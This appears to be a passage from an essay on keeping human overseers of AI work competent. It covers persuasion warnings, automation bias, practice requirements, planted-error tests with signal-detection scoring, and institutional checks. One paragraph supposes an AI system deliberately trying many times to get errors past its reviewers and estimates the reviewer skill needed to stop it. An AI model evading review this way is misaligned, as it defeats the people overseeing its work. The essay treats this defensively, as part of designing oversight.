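Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first spent a few seconds reading a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale, without significantly reducing their trust in AI more generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable extra effect.

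This is a large proportional effect for a few sentences, but the warning was accurate because the chatbot was trying to persuade. It might not be accurate for an overseer. An assistant that repeats a common mistake about statistics isn't trying to persuade anyone, so a reader who looks for signs of persuasion won't find any. People also read the warning just before a single conversation. If it appeared every day, they might stop reading it, as users of coding agents seem to do with permission requests. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also makes people resist accurate information, which would be a problem for someone who needs an AI's help to find errors.

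Efforts to prevent automation bias have a less encouraging record. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts are also prone to the bias and that training and instructions had not prevented it. These findings suggest that awareness of the bias, which the EU AI Act relies on, may not be enough to prevent it.

### Requiring practice

Nuclear and aviation regulators set some practice requirements themselves rather than leaving them all to employers. Under the US rules that Gan and Gan describe, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to stay on active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must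 have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

A count of landings doesn't show how well a pilot can fly by hand for longer periods. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to give pilots more practice at flying by hand. Three years later, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use automation stayed proficient at manual flying. The audit also found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often these pilots flew manually, which made it hard to tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

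Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to people who check AI work. Reviewers would have to do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular unaided tests, and work under supervision if they fell below the standard. This addresses the loss of skill directly and is much easier to adopt than a limit on how accurate AI advice may be.

The loss of output from unaided work is also easy to limit. Suppose AI makes a reviewer three times as fast and her employer reserves two hours of her 40-hour week for unaided work. She then completes 116 units of work instead of 120, a loss of about 3%. However fast AI made her, the loss couldn't exceed 5%, the share of her time that she spends without it. Nobody yet knows whether two hours a week would be enough to preserve her skill.

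The practice can be simulated. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulator training with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. Either way, the practice has to include reliable feedback. Without it, the biologist could analyse data by hand every Friday for a year, mistakenly drop the outliers each time, and only get quicker at making the same mistake.

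### Testing with planted errors

An employer can find out whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's dangerous commands and the false figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment tested people checking AI output in this way, but researchers have not used the method to track the same reviewers over several years.

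The share of errors caught isn't a sufficient score, because it ignores false alarms. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from signal detection theory:

score = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work flagged).

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose Tom catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of sound work, while Priya catches 60% and flags 2%. Priya's score is higher, at 2.31 to Tom's 1.68, even though he catches more errors. If both adjusted their standards to flag 5% of sound work, he would catch about 52% of errors and she would catch about 75%.

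The same test can show whether a reviewer adds anything to an automated checker. If the two have separate evidence, the square of their joint score should equal the sum of the squares of their individual scores. A reviewer who scores 1.5 alone and a checker that scores 2.0 alone should therefore reach √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5 together. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they would catch 80% of errors, compared with 64% for the checker alone. If the reviewer scores only 2.0 with the checker, she adds nothing. She may be deferring to it, or she may miss the same errors. Her unaided results help to distinguish the two, since a reviewer who is deferring will catch some of the checker's misses when she works alone.

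Such tests need many cases. In Gan and Gan's example, a score based on 100 faulty and 100 sound cases has a typical error of about 0.25. That score is precise enough to identify a very weak reviewer, but not to measure a small decline from one month to the next. Someone also has to prepare the cases and make sure the supposedly sound ones contain no faults.

The standard also has to be much higher if an AI system might deliberately try to get something past its reviewers, because it could try many times. Reviewers who catch half of the errors when the checker fails would need 6.3 times as much skill, in Gan and Gan's units, to catch 99%. Few employers would pay for that, and they might do better to suspend the system while the checker is down, which Gan and Gan also recommend considering.

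Planted errors can only test for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. If the head of the laboratory also learned statistics from a chatbot, she might treat a case with dropped outliers as sound and mark the biologist's approval of it as correct. An outside statistician could choose the cases, or the laboratory could use simulated data in which it knows there is no difference to find. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may focus on scoring well once the measure counts against them. A reviewer who loses pay for missing planted errors may learn what they look like and neglect other errors.

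### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Individual overseers will sometimes be tired, mistaken or under pressure, however good their tools are. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that democracies deal with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, and that AI oversight should do the same. He proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies:

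- Justification: an institution should have evidence that its overseers can do the job.
- Periodical mandates: outside auditors should rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
- Collective decisions: groups should make important judgments.
- Limited competence: no single oversight body should gather too much power.
- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision harms should be able to appeal or sue.
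- Transparency: the public should know how oversight works and how well it performs.

These principles can conflict. A new auditor is less likely to be friendly with the developer but knows less about its systems. Groups can correct their members' mistakes or amplify them. Laux notes that a draft of the AI Act required two people to confirm a biometric match but didn't explain why two are better than one. He argues that the law should require a third person if the aim is to pool their judgment. Laux expects his principles to help more with bad incentives than with missing competence. They have not been tested experimentally.

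A simpler step is to separate the role of requesting work from the role of approving it. The person who asks an agent to do a job usually also approves its actions, so her deadline gives her a reason to say yes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers should not benefit from approving the output. Passi and Singh add that overseers need time, authority and access to records, and that organisations should arrange an independent review after an incident. Without these, a company can blame the user for a failure she had no realistic way to prevent. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to act creates only an illusion of control.

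Having someone other than the requester review the work removes a motive for approving bad work. It doesn't correct misconceptions the two people share, so it doesn't help much if both learned the subject from the same model. A separate reviewer also costs a salary and may know less about the work than the requester. Developers can apply the same separation to training by using only approvals from people who had nothing to gain by giving them.

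Consulting several AI sources could address shared misconceptions, depending on how the sources differ. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes chatbots that display several personas with different perspectives side by side. This might encourage users to compare answers instead of accepting the first one, but the paper reviews earlier research and didn't test the design on users. The personas also typically run on the same underlying model, so they can differ in tone and emphasis while sharing a factual error. Comparing models trained on different sources, like the local aggregators in Acemoglu and colleagues' work, would be more likely to reveal mistakes, though separate models would cost more than different personas.

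### Schools and developers' guidelines

Schools could restrict AI use so that students learn skills before they come to rely on it. This would help people who might otherwise never learn a skill, a problem that later practice requirements can't solve. But a complete ban would also rule out guided tutors that don't appear to harm learning, and students could still use chatbots at home. These students wouldn't review AI work in their jobs until years later. In the meantime, schools could compare students' unaided results from before and after a restriction, although other changes in the schools would complicate the comparison.

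Developers can also try to make their models encourage independent thought, and some of their published guidelines for model behavior cover this directly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to offer balanced perspectives, to foster independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own.

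The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code without learning how to write it. That rule is sensible for most users, who have good reasons not to learn everything. It is less suitable for oversight, because a programmer who is happy not to learn today may be reviewing AI-written code next year. Much of the harm from her choice would then fall on colleagues and customers who were never asked to endorse it.

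A model that follows such guidelines could weaken the first link in the loop and reach far more people than any employer's training programme. But the guidelines' stated aim is not evidence that users think more independently. A developer could test whether they do by giving some users a model trained with the guidelines and others a model trained without them, then removing both models after a few months and comparing what the two groups can do alone.
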